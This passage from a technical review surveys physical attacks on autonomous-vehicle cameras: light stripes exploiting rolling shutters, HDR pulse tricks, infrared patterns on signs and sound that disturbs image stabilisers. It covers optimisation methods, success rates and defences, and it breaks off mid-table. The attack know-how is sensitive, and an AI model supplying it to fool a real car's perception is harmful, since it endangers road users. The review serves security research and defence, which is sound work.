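The paper lists success rates of up to 94% and 97% among its main contributions, but these come from the best runs. A black-box attacker who could query the classifier did almost as well on the stop sign, with 73.4% for GhostStripe1 and 82.4% for GhostStripe2. But in a stationary test, the black-box version of GhostStripe1 never fooled the classifier on a yield sign. Guo and colleagues suggest that the sign's triangular shape makes it harder to attack.

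GhostStripe2 succeeded less often at greater distances. When the sign first came into view, at about 32 metres, the classifier returned the chosen label in 46.7% of frames. Within 25 metres, it did so in more than 80%. Speed made no noticeable difference between 10 and 30 kilometres an hour, but these are low speeds for most roads. Guo and colleagues expect much faster cars to require quicker equipment.

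Guo and colleagues varied exposure and ambient light on an indoor model road at one-tenth scale. The targeted attack worked well at every distance they tried when the exposure was 1/750 of a second or less. At 1/500 it worked well only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres on a full-size road, and at 1/250 it failed at every distance, much as Sayles and colleagues had found with the mug. Brighter ambient light also weakened the attack, and Guo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to avoid signs in direct sunlight, which usually exceeds 100,000 lux.

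Bright ambient light shortens the exposure, which sharpens the stripes, but it also overpowers LEDs that illuminate a sign. In dim light the LEDs stand out, but the longer exposure blurs the stripes. A laser aimed into the lens can compete with bright ambient light more easily because little of its light is lost, but a long exposure still blurs its stripes.

GhostStripe may also be less invisible than the paper's title implies. Guo and colleagues put the limit of human flicker perception at 50 to 90 flashes a second, but their camera takes 30 frames a second, so a lamp that plays its signal once per frame and then goes dark could visibly flicker. They suggest filling the gaps with more of the signal, but only for the version that lacks frame timing information. They left testing whether people notice either version to future work.

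### Coloured stripes and traffic lights

In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) shone a laser into a camera to add a red or green stripe to the image and change the recognised colour of a traffic light. They tested five cameras and two recognition systems, including that of Apollo, an open driving platform. The stripe interfered least with detection of the traffic light when it covered the whole light. In stationary tests, the systems read green as red in 45% of cases and red as green in 21%. On the most vulnerable camera, the rates were 86.25% and 30%. They then aimed the laser by hand from 40 to 80 metres at a car moving at up to 20 kilometres an hour. This time red was read as green more often, in 16 of 38 trials, compared with 9 of 50 for green read as red. When they replayed their best results in a driving simulator, the car began to brake or move within half a second of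 the false colour change, and in some cases it ran a red light.

The attacker cannot know where the stripe will land without feedback from the camera. Yan and colleagues suggest letting the stripe drift slowly, so that it covers the traffic light for a few seconds. It is also hard to hit a small lens on a moving car. In 2024 Chen, Rampazzi and several co-authors avoided this problem by pointing the laser at the traffic light itself, where reflectors behind the lamps scatter the beam. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which tests printed patches on traffic-light detectors, points out that the 2024 study measured only how models classified the light's colour, not whether they could still detect the light.

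### Detecting the stripes

Köhler and colleagues tested how well three common measures of image distortion, including the structural similarity index (SSIM), could detect their stripe attack and simple blinding. Each measure scored how much a frame differed from the previous one, and a score above a threshold raised an alarm. For blinding, the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect detection, was between 0.99 and 1.0. For the stripes at the sunny-day exposure, it was 0.61, 0.68 and 0.80. With the threshold set to avoid all false alarms, one measure caught every blinding attack but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks.

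This shows that the stripes can pass for ordinary changes between frames, but not that the strongest attack can. The quoted scores are for the long pulse with the short exposure, or a very short pulse with the long exposure. The setting that hid up to 90% of objects used both the long pulse and the long exposure, and Köhler and colleagues note that longer pulses are easier to detect. Overall distortion scores are also a weak test, because a few sharp edges can affect a detector more than they affect the score.

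The other method detects the stripes directly. An object detector's backbone extracts features from the picture, and its first layer already responds to edges. Köhler and colleagues attached a small network to that layer and trained it to distinguish striped frames from clean ones. Its four versions classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly, missing 7 to 32 attacks and raising up to 11 false alarms. The added computing time was too small to measure reliably.

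One version raised no false alarms. The worst raised them in 11 of 3,560 frames, or about one every 13 seconds at 25 frames a second, so a car would have to wait for several suspicious frames before reacting. The training and test stripes came from the same camera, and the researchers laid them over the frames digitally. They did not test the method on live attacks, on stripes from another camera, or against an adaptive attacker who softens the edges.

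### Changing the shutter

A global shutter prevents the stripes because a pulse of light brightens every row equally. The attacker can still blind the camera, but blinding is easier to detect. Köhler and colleagues tested only one global-shutter camera, but the physics makes it very likely that others behave the same way. The main obstacle is cost. The sensor needs extra memory and a larger chip to store the charge from every pixel until it is read, and manufacturers would have to replace cameras already in use.

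A longer exposure would have a similar effect without extra hardware, but it blurs motion. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 5.6 centimetres in 1/250 of a second. Guo and colleagues say that driving cameras usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second, and their attack begins to work well at roughly that exposure.

Yan and colleagues propose changing the order in which the sensor exposes its rows. In one version the order is random, so a light pulse hits rows scattered across the picture instead of a solid band. They showed this in a simulated image but did not build such a sensor or test a recognition system on the result. Random ordering should stop an attacker from placing a coloured band over a traffic light. It is less clear whether it would also protect an object detector, because Köhler and colleagues found that many narrow stripes hid more objects than one wide stripe.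 Exposing rows out of order would also give moving objects jagged outlines, which the software would have to correct.

The other version reads the rows in the normal order but starts each frame at a random row. The band remains but appears at a new height in every frame, so the wrong label should appear only occasionally. Yan and colleagues did not simulate this version. Guo and colleagues also recommend shuffling the rows, but warn that it would place new demands and costs on camera and car makers.

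### Pulsed light against HDR cameras

Another kind of timing attack exploits high dynamic range (HDR) imaging and does not depend on the order of the rows. Many cameras use HDR, merging several exposures of different lengths into one picture with detail in both bright and dark areas. Merging them correctly relies on the lighting staying constant between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, violate this assumption with pulses that add much more light to some exposures than to others. The merged picture can then be darker than it would be without the added light.

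The experiments covered eight cameras and compared the pulses with steady light and with randomly timed flashes. Extreme darkening affected 50.0% of frames on an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% on a Wyze security camera. The Wyze camera went into its low-visibility response in all ten trials with the attack and in none with either kind of control light, so brightness or flicker alone probably didn't cause the effect. In simulation, the attack worked best in low ambient light, at short distance, and with the lamp aimed almost straight at the camera.

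Domeke and colleagues also tested a stationary device running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The area around a traffic cone darkened severely in 23.0% of frames, and the display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path warning that had appeared in the control trials. They do not say which part of the software failed. They measured picture quality and checked the display, so their results cannot be compared with the label and detection rates of the stripe attacks.

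Domeke and colleagues propose a defence that compares the exposures and discards any that do not fit before merging the rest. In a night-time test with three exposures per picture, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. They ran this test in their own software, not inside a commercial camera. A global shutter alone should not prevent the attack, because it exposes the rows together but may still take the exposures one after another. Sensors that capture the bright and dark parts of a scene at the same moment would avoid the problem, and Domeke and colleagues exclude them from the attack's scope.

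## Infrared light that cameras record and people do not see

Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, so it is hard for people to see even when it does not flicker. A camera without a suitable filter records it. An attacker can therefore shine a near-infrared pattern onto a sign, and the pattern will appear in the camera's picture though a driver is unlikely to see it.

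### Why silicon responds to infrared

A sensor cell registers light when a photon frees an electron in the silicon, which takes an energy $E_g$ of about 1.12 electronvolts. Photons of longer wavelength carry less energy, so the longest wavelength that silicon can detect is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{hc}{E_g} \approx \frac{1240\ \text{eV nm}}{1.12\ \text{eV}} \approx 1{,}100\ \text{nm}$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant and $c$ the speed of light. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *I Can See the Light*, put the limit of human vision at about 700 nanometres. Between the two limits lies a wide band that silicon detects and people do not.

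Most cameras have an infrared-blocking filter in front of the sensor, which keeps the recorded colours close to what people see. Some driving cameras omit it because the infrared light from the moon and many lamps helps them at night and allows shorter exposures. Wang and colleagues also estimate that a filter would add 10 to 15% to the cost of each car camera. Cost seems a weaker reason than night vision, since ordinary commercial cameras usually include a filter.

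Nobody outside the industry knows how many cars have cameras without infrared filters. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, note that manufacturers seldom disclose this. They and later researchers cite Wang and colleagues as the source for the Tesla Model 3 having no filter, so the evidence for that car comes largely from one study. Some cameras are not sensitive enough to infrared to be attacked. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes an earlier test in which infrared LEDs had no effect on a camera, which is consistent with the camera having a filter.

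### The colour that infrared adds to a sign

Each cell of a colour sensor sits under a red, green or blue filter. These filters also let some infrared through, so an infrared lamp raises all three channels. How much each channel rises depends on the sensor, so the added colour may be purple, magenta or orange. On one automotive camera, Sato and colleagues found the largest increase in the blue channel.

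Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, measured the largest increase in red. Their channel model predicts the recorded value $I_c$ in colour channel $c$ from the value $V_c$ under ambient light alone:

$$I_c = V_c + \rho_c\, V_{\text{red}}$$

The factor $\rho_c$ comes from photographs of signs taken with the lamp off and on, in ambient light of 100 to 6,000 lux. It shrinks as the ambient light increases because the lamp's output is fixed.

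Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.4 for red and 0.2 for green and blue. White lettering recorded as (180, 180, 180) becomes a pinkish (252, 216, 216), and red paint at (180, 40, 40) becomes a lighter red, (252, 76, 76). Black paint at (20, 20, 20) hardly changes. The model in effect estimates how much infrared a paint reflects from its red value, which could fail for a black ink that reflects infrared well. Zimmer and colleagues tested the model on a dataset of 50 pairs of photographs. Attacks computed on the real infrared pictures always succeeded, while those computed on the simulated ones succeeded 88 to 94% of the time, so the model underestimated the attack on these signs.

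### From a single spot to a chosen label

Sato and colleagues shone a round laser spot onto the sign and used an optimiser to set its horizontal and vertical position, diameter and brightness. Adjusting these settings was enough to make a classifier fail, but gave little control over which wrong label it returned. When a car approached a speed-limit sign at night, one classifier was wrong in every frame but never returned the label predicted in simulation.

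To get that control without the cost of an infrared projector, Zimmer and colleagues placed a printed transparent film in front of an infrared lamp. Dark squares on the film block the lamp, so the matching parts of the sign keep their normal colour while the rest shifts towards red.

Dividing the picture into a grid simplifies the optimisation considerably. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, but a grid of 14-by-14-pixel squares has only 256 squares, and the attacker only has to choose whether each one is dark or clear. This still allows far more patterns than a single spot.

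The search needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its internals, so the attack is black-box. For a targeted attack the loss is

$$L = \max_{i \neq t} f_i - f_t$$

where $f_i$ is the probability of label $i$ and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The loss becomes negative once $t$ is the most probable label. The program starts with $k$ dark squares in random places, moves some of them at random, and keeps the new pattern only if the loss falls. At step $i$ of at most $Q$, it moves

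$$k(i) = \left\lceil \frac{k}{2}\left(\frac{2}{k}\right)^{i/Q} \right\rceil$$

squares. With 192 dark squares, it moves 96 at first, 10 halfway through and one at the end, so large changes come first and small corrections later. For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues also averaged the loss over simulated viewing angles, sizes, brightness, blur and misalignment.

They tried only hiding attacks against object detectors, using the detector's highest label probability minus its detection threshold as the loss. The targeted results therefore apply only to image classifiers that receive a cropped image of the sign.

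### Results on image files

The table shows the simulated success rates that Zimmer and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026. The first four columns of results are for a classifier of German signs that correctly classified 98.76% of clean test pictures. The targeted tests used 150 pictures of each type of sign. The last column is for the object detector YOLOv8, tested on 225 pictures.

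| Ambient light | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Speed limit read as the highest limit | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any sign read as any other | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.6% | 99.8% | 73.4% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 95.9% | 57.2% | 89.0% | 99.2% |
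| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% | 84.5% |

Getting one speed limit sign misclassified as another was easier than getting a stop sign misclassified as a speed limit sign, probably because speed limit signs look more alike. A classifier of American signs was more vulnerable, and labeled stop signs as the attacker's chosen speed limit in 98.5% of cases at 10 lux.

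Zimmer and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need to query the classifier in the target car, because the patterns transfer between models. In their untargeted tests at 10 lux, patterns computed for one classifier fooled a different one in roughly 56 to 77% of cases. Hiding attacks transferred between the two detectors in over 93% of cases. The paper reports no transfer rates for targeted attacks, which usually transfer less well, so an attacker who wants to choose the label may still need access to a very similar model.

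### Results through a camera

The physical tests used a hobbyist camera module without an infrared filter, at about 1,000 lux. The lamp stood two metres from the sign, and for the classifier tests the camera was four metres ahead of the sign and two metres to the side. Zimmer and colleagues chose one pair of signs for each goal, such as a limit of 100 to be misread as 30, and tried ten patterns on each pair. Indoors, all ten worked for every goal. In a car park, nine made the classifier report a lower speed limit, eight made it report a higher one, and all ten made it classify a stop sign as a speed limit. The classifier identified the signs correctly when the lamp shone on them without a pattern, so the patterns caused the errors.

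Ten successes in only ten trials are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Still, the average success rate stayed above 90% at almost all camera positions between four and nine metres, and nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera, an automotive model that Zimmer and colleagues had not designed them for.

A light level of 1,000 lux is typical of a dim day outdoors, though they describe these conditions as bright. Lovisotto and colleagues estimate a sunny day at about 18,000 lux, and the simulated attack on the classifier had almost stopped working at 5,000 lux. The infrared pattern works in more ambient light than the visible projections in *SLAP*, which needed less than about 400 lux. Headlights made no significant difference, because European rules limit how much light they may cast at the height of a sign.

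A printed film also carries only one pattern. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) proposes an infrared LED display that can switch patterns and that the attacker can trigger remotely. The display relies on persistence of vision, in which flashes from moving LEDs merge into a picture. A camera merges only the flashes that fall within one exposure, so short daytime exposures could make it harder to capture the whole picture.

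### What happened on moving vehicles

The studies by Wang, Sato and Zimmer and their colleagues all included a moving vehicle, but they measured different things.

| Light source | What the attacker aims at | Knowledge of the model | Result while driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDs (Wang) | The camera, or its field of view | No access needed | Estimated position became useless at 6 to 8 km/h |
| Laser spot (Sato) | The sign | Output probabilities | Any wrong label in 80 to 100% of frames at 5 to 13 km/h |
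| Lamp and printed film (Zimmer) | The sign | Output probabilities | Chosen wrong label in 84.5 to 99.4% of frames at 10 and 30 km/h |

Wang and colleagues fitted an indoor car park with 74 blinking infrared LEDs. The test vehicle located itself by matching distinctive points between camera frames, and because the LEDs looked alike, it matched the wrong points. Its calculated path broke into pieces and at one point led into the sky. The attack disrupted navigation rather than classification. The researchers show only one path with the attack and one without.

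They also tested a Tesla Model 3, the only production car in the three studies. When they lit infrared LEDs inside a small model traffic light up to about ten metres away, the car's display showed a red traffic light. In another test, they blinded two of the car's three forward cameras and shone LEDs into the third from a drone. The display then showed an extra vehicle and a pedestrian. They give no success rates and report only what the display showed, not whether the car braked.

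Aiming a laser at a sign is easier than tracking a camera on a moving car. A laser beam also spreads little, and Sato and colleagues' attack worked with the laser up to 25 metres from the sign. For the daytime tests, at about 980 lux, they moved the laser to 1.5 metres from the sign for safety. They think strong sunshine would require a laser in the most hazardous class. The attack's success also depended on the type of model. Against the general-purpose detector YOLOv3, a spot that hid a stop sign at six metres failed at four, five and seven.

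Zimmer and colleagues filmed each approach to the sign from 30 metres. Their best result, a 99.4% success rate, comes from one 163-frame video in which the attack failed in a single frame. A wrong label that stable would probably pass a check that compares labels over time. But they gave the classifier frames already cropped to the sign, and they did not test any manufacturer's software. They reported the vulnerability to Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the sensor maker OnSemi.

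### Who or what would notice

Only Wang and colleagues surveyed people about whether they could see infrared light. Of 100 men and 100 women aged 18 to 50, seven could see light with wavelengths longer than 780 nanometres, and none could see it beyond 900. With a sample of 200, the true share who can see beyond 900 nanometres could still be as high as about 1.5%. The survey covered infrared light in general and did not test drivers looking at a lit sign. The paper also doesn't describe how bright the lights were or how dark the room was.

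The main laser in *Invisible Reflections* operated at 780 nanometres, at the edge of this range. Sato and colleagues illustrated what people see with a picture from a normal camera with an infrared filter. The picture supports the claim that such a camera misses the reflection, but a filter may block light that a sensitive eye can still detect. Neither Sato and colleagues nor Zimmer and colleagues report a test with human observers.

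Another camera without an infrared filter would record the pattern. Zimmer and colleagues used an infrared camera as a viewfinder to align the film, and a night-vision security camera pointed at the sign could also reveal the pattern. The image sensors in Wang and colleagues' tests recorded infrared LEDs pointed straight at them, so some ordinary cameras may also show the lamp. An infrared meter placed in the beam should respond, though no one in these studies tried one. A lux meter would register little because it is designed to match the eye's sensitivity. People can see the lamp and its housing without any instrument.

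### Filters and software defences

An infrared-blocking filter prevents the attack by keeping infrared light from the camera's sensor. Zimmer and colleagues say it would completely mask the pattern, and Sato and colleagues recommend either a filter or another adequate defence. The objection is that a filtered camera loses night vision, but none of the three studies measures how many more pedestrians or lane markings it would miss, so a manufacturer can't judge whether the protection is worth the loss. Newer sensor designs are meant to suppress infrared by day and keep it at night, but the attack is strongest in low light. Zimmer and colleagues also tried covering the sign with infrared-absorbing film, which made the sign much harder to recognise in ordinary light.

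A software approach does not have to change the camera. The table gives the measured results. The first four rows come from simulation at 10 lux, and the others come from photographs of real attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded or went undetected | Clean pictures handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Smoothing over a small area | 61.8% | 96.6% |
| Smoothing over a larger area | 67.7% | 95.4% |
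| Adversarial training | 62.9% | 98.7% |
| Counting shapes, camera still | 2.1% | 100% |
| Counting shapes, camera moving | 25.3% | 96.6% |
| Laser speckle, daytime | 4% | 97.3% |
| Laser speckle, night | 8% | 93.3% |

Zimmer and colleagues' own defence uses a segmentation model, which divides an image into regions, to count the shapes in the picture of the sign. The projected squares add many shapes, and the defence raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on the same images they used to report the results, with one threshold for the still camera and a much lower one for the moving car. In the driving test, the defence raised a false alarm on about one in 30 clean frames.

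The evaluation did not include an adaptive attacker, who could use fewer squares. In simulation at 2,000 lux, patterns with at most 16 dark squares still made the classifier read speed limit signs as the highest limit in 87% of cases and as the lowest in 57%. Such patterns would probably produce fewer shapes, though they might work less reliably through a camera.

Sato and colleagues' speckle test detects the grainy pattern that laser light forms on a rough surface. They tried it on 75 clean and 75 attacked pictures taken by day, and the same number taken at night. Their list of contributions gives the daytime detection rate (96%) alongside the night-time false-alarm rate (6.7%), so the two figures together do not describe the test's performance at either time. The test would not work well against Zimmer and colleagues' lamp, because its light does not produce strong speckle.

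Sato and colleagues also evaluated PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of a picture in turn and checks whether the label stays the same. It lowered accuracy from 95% to 82% on clean signs and from 29% to 4% on signs under simulated attack. The defence's main assumption is that a partly covered picture can still be classified correctly, which fails here because covering one digit of a speed limit can remove the information needed to read it.

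Wang and colleagues proposed checking whether a magenta light has a reflection nearby, because their camera recorded visible light reflected from a wall but no reflected infrared. Later experiments show that this is not a general rule, since both attacks on signs depend on reflected infrared. A less sensitive camera or a partial filter could explain the difference. The check might still expose a false traffic light, but it does not apply to a sign, which emits no light of its own.

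## Sound that disturbs image stabilisation

Sound of the right frequency can make a camera's stabiliser correct for shake that never happened, which blurs the picture. Because the attack sends no light to the camera, an infrared filter does not stop it. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used the blur to hide objects from object detectors, create false detections and change how objects were labelled. The paper did not test image classifiers, though a later study did so with simulated blur.

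### How sound becomes a false movement

A stabiliser usually relies on an accelerometer, which measures changes in speed, and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. Both contain a microscopic mass on springs. When the camera moves, the mass lags behind, and the sensor measures this displacement as a change in electrical capacitance. Sound also pushes on the mass, normally too weakly to matter, but at the mass's natural frequency each push arrives in step with the swing and makes it larger.

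This vibration is much faster than the shake of a hand or a car, but the aliasing described in the first section makes it appear as slow movement in the sensor's readings. If the vibration frequency is an exact multiple of the sampling rate, the sensor measures the mass at the same point in its swing every time. The output is then constant, as in a steady turn, and the attacker can make it larger or smaller by changing the volume of the sound. Ji and colleagues took this technique from earlier work on accelerometers and say it gives control over a sensor for several seconds.

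The stabiliser responds to the false motion reading with an equal and opposite correction. Since there was no movement to cancel, the correction moves the image across the sensor during the exposure. In the phone that Ji and colleagues tested, white noise, conversation and tones at other frequencies did not produce comparable false readings at the same volume.

### How much blur a false reading causes

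Suppose that the accelerometer reports a sideways acceleration $a$ during an exposure of length $T$. A camera that really accelerated from rest would move $\tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$ in that time, so the stabiliser corrects by the same distance. For an object at distance $u$, seen through a lens of focal length $f$, the image shifts by

$$L = \frac{f\,a\,T^2}{2u}$$

If $f$ is in pixels, so is $L$. The result is linear blur, which smears the whole picture equally in one direction. A false acceleration towards or away from the scene instead causes radial blur, which moves a point $r$ pixels from the centre by $aT^2r/(2u)$.

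Rotational blur comes from the gyroscope. If it reports that the camera is rolling, or turning about the line of sight, at an angular velocity $\omega$, the picture turns through the angle $\omega T$. A point $r$ pixels from the centre of rotation moves by

$$d = \omega\,T\,r$$

The following calculation uses illustrative values, not ones from the paper. It assumes a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object 10 metres away and a point 500 pixels from the image centre. The longest exposure in the table is about the maximum for video at 30 frames a second.

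| Exposure | Shift from a false acceleration of 5 m/s² | Shift from a false roll of 0.5 rad/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 s | 0.001 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 0.02 s | 0.1 pixels | 5 pixels |
| 0.033 s | 0.3 pixels | 8 pixels |

In this model, false acceleration has almost no effect on distant objects. Ji and colleagues illustrate linear blur with a shift of 15 pixels, which would take a false acceleration of 750 m/s² at an exposure of 0.02 seconds. That is about 76 times gravity, and phone accelerometers usually measure no more than about 16 times gravity. Their example of rotational blur, a turn of 3 degrees, would take a false rotation rate of 2.6 rad/s, which is much easier to reach.

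The paper's optimisation limits the false readings to $|a_x + a_y + a_z| < \xi_1$ and $|\omega| < \xi_2$, but the paper gives no values for $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$. A reader therefore can't check whether sound could produce the simulated blurs. The paper uses 0.5 rad/s as the target reading in a test of distance, not as a limit on the simulation.

The model also leaves out false turns to the side and up or down, because predicting their effects requires parts of the scene outside the picture. These turns could matter more than acceleration. A sideways turn at angular speed $\omega$ shifts the middle of the picture by about $f\omega T$, or 10 pixels for 0.5 rad/s and an exposure of 0.02 seconds.

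All these shifts depend heavily on exposure time. At 1/500 of a second, the usual upper limit that Guo and colleagues gave for driving cameras, the false roll in the table moves the point by only half a pixel. The attack should therefore be stronger at night, when cameras use longer exposures, than in daylight.

### Searching for a harmful blur

To simulate an attack, Ji and colleagues combine the three kinds of blur. Each pixel of the blurred picture $B$ is the average of the points in the clean picture $X$ that pass over it during the exposure:

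$$B(i,j) = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} X(i+u_k,\; j+v_k)$$

The exposure is divided into $n$ steps, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the displacements at step $k$. All the displacements depend on only four numbers, which are the false acceleration along each of three axes and the false roll.

The attacker is black-box with respect to the detector and sees only its boxes, labels and confidence scores. For a hiding attack, the search minimises

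$$w_1\, S^B S^C + w_2\, \|\Delta\|_p$$

where $S^B$ is the detector's confidence in the box, $S^C$ is its confidence in the label, and $\Delta$ is the change to the picture. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much the attacker cares about success compared with using little blur. For a creating attack, the objective rewards confidence in the chosen class and penalises overlap with existing objects, so that the false object appears in an empty part of the scene. For an altering attack, it rewards overlap with the original box.

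The program chooses the four numbers by Bayesian optimisation, using only the detector's outputs. It builds a statistical model of the objective from the blurs already tried, and uses it to estimate the score of each untried blur and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then picks a blur that looks promising or very uncertain, runs the detector on the blurred picture, and updates the model with the result. This method suits a problem with four unknowns much better than one with thousands of independent pixels.

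Having only four unknowns also restricts the attacker. The blur covers the whole picture, so the attacker can't hide one car and leave the car beside it sharp.

### Results on simulated pictures

Ji and colleagues applied computed blurs to 200 pictures from each of two driving datasets. They tested YOLO V3, V4 and V5, Faster R-CNN, and the detector used in Apollo. Hiding attacks succeeded 100% of the time on all five detectors. For the other attacks, the table gives the range of average success rates across detectors and datasets.

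| Attack | Any class | Any class in a group that matters for driving | One chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | 69.5–97.9% | 68.5–96.9% | 16.6–46.2% |
| Altering | 67.0–99.6% | 82.2–98.2% | 16.6–34.1% |

The middle column leaves out Apollo, which hardly detects anything outside that group. For altering attacks, the column counts changes from a relevant class, such as a car, to an irrelevant one, such as a bird, or the reverse.

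The 100% score for hiding depends on how much blur the simulation allowed. Any detector will miss an object if the picture is blurred enough, and the penalty on $\Delta$ discourages heavy blur but doesn't rule it out. The score shows that a suitable blur exists, but without the values of $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, we can't tell whether a speaker can cause it.

The attacker has little control over which object appears. The search created a car in 57.5 to 90.5% of pictures, but a stop sign in only 0.5 to 16.5%. Blur can smear existing edges and colours into a rough car shape more easily than into a red octagon with white letters.

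Success rates varied little with weather, type of road or picture resolution, but creating and altering attacks succeeded slightly less often on night pictures. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop at night to the large number of dark pixels. However, they blurred existing photographs, so the comparison does not include the longer exposures that would help the attacker at night.

### The test in a moving car

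For the physical test, Ji and colleagues mounted a smartphone with optical and electronic stabilisation in a car and placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from it. They drove through a city at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. In each scene, they took a clear picture, computed the attack on a remote server, played the sound and, once it was stable, recorded for five seconds. This gave 12 videos with 1,800 frames in total, which they later ran through Faster R-CNN. Each percentage below comes from one video.

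| Scene | Hiding | Creating | Altering |
|---|---|---|---|
| City lane | Person, 98.1% | Truck, 17.1% | Car to bus, 81.4% |
| City crossroad | Car, 100% | Bus, 75.7% | Car to boat, 54.4% |
| Tunnel | Car, 100% | Truck, 43.9% | Traffic light to person, 15.0% |
| Campus road | Car, 95.2% | Person, 37.9% | Car to person, 21.7% |
| Average | 98.3% | 43.7% | 43.1% |

Neighbouring frames are too similar to count as separate trials, so each average is based on four recordings. The large differences between scenes suggest that four other recordings could give quite different averages for creating and altering.

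These two averages are higher than the simulated rates for one chosen class on the same detector, which were 37.9 and 40.9% for creating and 20.5 and 30.6% for altering. Physical attacks normally do worse than their simulations. A likely explanation is that the physical goals suited their scenes, since the goals varied by scene and the paper does not say how the researchers chose them.

The hiding result is more consistent, but the paper doesn't report an error rate for the same drives with the speaker off. At these speeds the car travels 28 to 42 metres in five seconds, so an object may become easier or harder to detect for reasons unrelated to the sound. Still, without some disturbance, a detector that finds a car in the clear picture would be unlikely to miss it in every later frame.

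In a separate test, Ji and colleagues varied the speaker's distance from 10 to 120 centimetres and measured how much power it needed to cause a false rotation reading of 0.5 rad/s. At 110 centimetres, modest power was enough. They measured only the gyroscope's output, not whether the detector made errors at that distance. In open air, keeping the same loudness at ten times the distance takes about 100 times the power, plus more to make up for the ultrasound that air absorbs.

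Ji and colleagues list three limitations. They did not attack the built-in camera of an autonomous vehicle. Their model assumes that the stabiliser makes a perfectly opposite movement, but real stabilisers are more complicated. The search works on a single picture, and a sustained attack would need better methods. They add that it is unclear which current products are at risk. An extended version of the study, *Adversarial Computer Vision via Acoustic Manipulation of Camera Sensors* (2023), adds attacks on two lane-detection models.

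### A printed patch that waits for sound

An attacker who uses only blur in a creating attack has to make a false object out of whatever is in the scene. A printed patch provides better material, but an ordinary adversarial patch affects every passing car and may soon attract attention. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), first presented at USENIX Security in 2023, describes a patch that is harmless in a sharp image and fools the model only when sound blurs the image.

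They also measured the blur instead of assuming a perfect stabiliser. The attacker plays a sound at a camera of the same model as the target, photographs a scene with and without it, and computes the blur that turns one picture into the other. The patch then only has to respond to blurs that the sound can produce. In practice, the attacker can't control two of the gyroscope's axes separately because they resonate at the same frequency. This suggests that in a real camera, straight-line blur comes more from false rotation than from the false acceleration in the earlier model.

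The optimiser looks for a patch $p$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{pos}} + \lambda L_{\text{neg}}\big] + \alpha L_{\text{TV}} + \beta L_{\text{content}}$$

For an image classifier, minimising $L_{\text{pos}} = -\log p_t$ raises the probability $p_t$ of the attacker's chosen label in the blurred picture, and minimising $L_{\text{neg}} = -\log(1-p_t)$ lowers it in the sharp picture. The average covers different backgrounds, positions, sizes, angles and colours. $L_{\text{TV}}$ discourages fine detail, and $L_{\text{content}}$ makes the patch resemble an ordinary picture, such as a cartoon character.

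In simulation, Zhu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the patch worked with the blur and had no effect without it. By this stricter definition, hiding attacks on three object detectors succeeded in 88.4% of cases on average, and creating attacks in 91.9%. Altering attacks on eight image classifiers succeeded in 85.7% on average. Success rates varied widely between labels. On Inception v3, the patch for "traffic light" worked more than 99% of the time, while the one for "trolleybus" worked 0.04% of the time.

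The main experiments assume a white-box attacker. Patches transferred between YOLO V3 and V5 in 86% of cases on average, but between either of these and Faster R-CNN in 49%. Patches computed jointly for three related classifiers fooled five others in 38% or 46% of cases, depending on which three the attacker used.

The patch would lose its main advantage if ordinary driving blur activated it. Zhu and colleagues simulated the blur of a car at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour in poor light, and the patch never activated in 500 pictures. With blur five times as strong, which they associate with speeds of 200 to 300 kilometres an hour, it activated in 5.2% of pictures. Blurs that differed from the intended one in direction or strength activated it in about 1% of cases on average, mostly when the two blurs were similar.

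The road tests used a phone mounted on a small autonomous vehicle, which drove towards the printed patch on closed roads. The sound came from inside the car, from a following car or from the roadside. Against object detectors, hiding attacks reached a success rate of 100% and creating attacks 86.4%, and the attack worked from at most about 6 metres. These rates cover only the best 150 consecutive frames of each video, about five seconds at 30 frames a second, so an attack could fail for the rest of the approach without lowering them. The road tests covered only object detectors, so the result for image classifiers still comes only from simulation.

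### Blur and the memory of a tracker

A car or drone often has to follow an object over time as well as detect it. A tracker gives each object an identity and is meant to keep it from frame to frame. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) targets a newer kind of tracker that carries a learned memory of each object forward.

Bouzidi and colleagues simulated acoustic blur on videos of pedestrians and used gradients from inside the tracker to choose the blur that most disrupted this memory. They measured performance with HOTA, a score out of 100 that combines how well a tracker finds objects and how well it keeps track of their identities. The table shows how many HOTA points each tracker lost.

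| Tracker | About 21 people per frame | About 150 people per frame |
|---|---|---|
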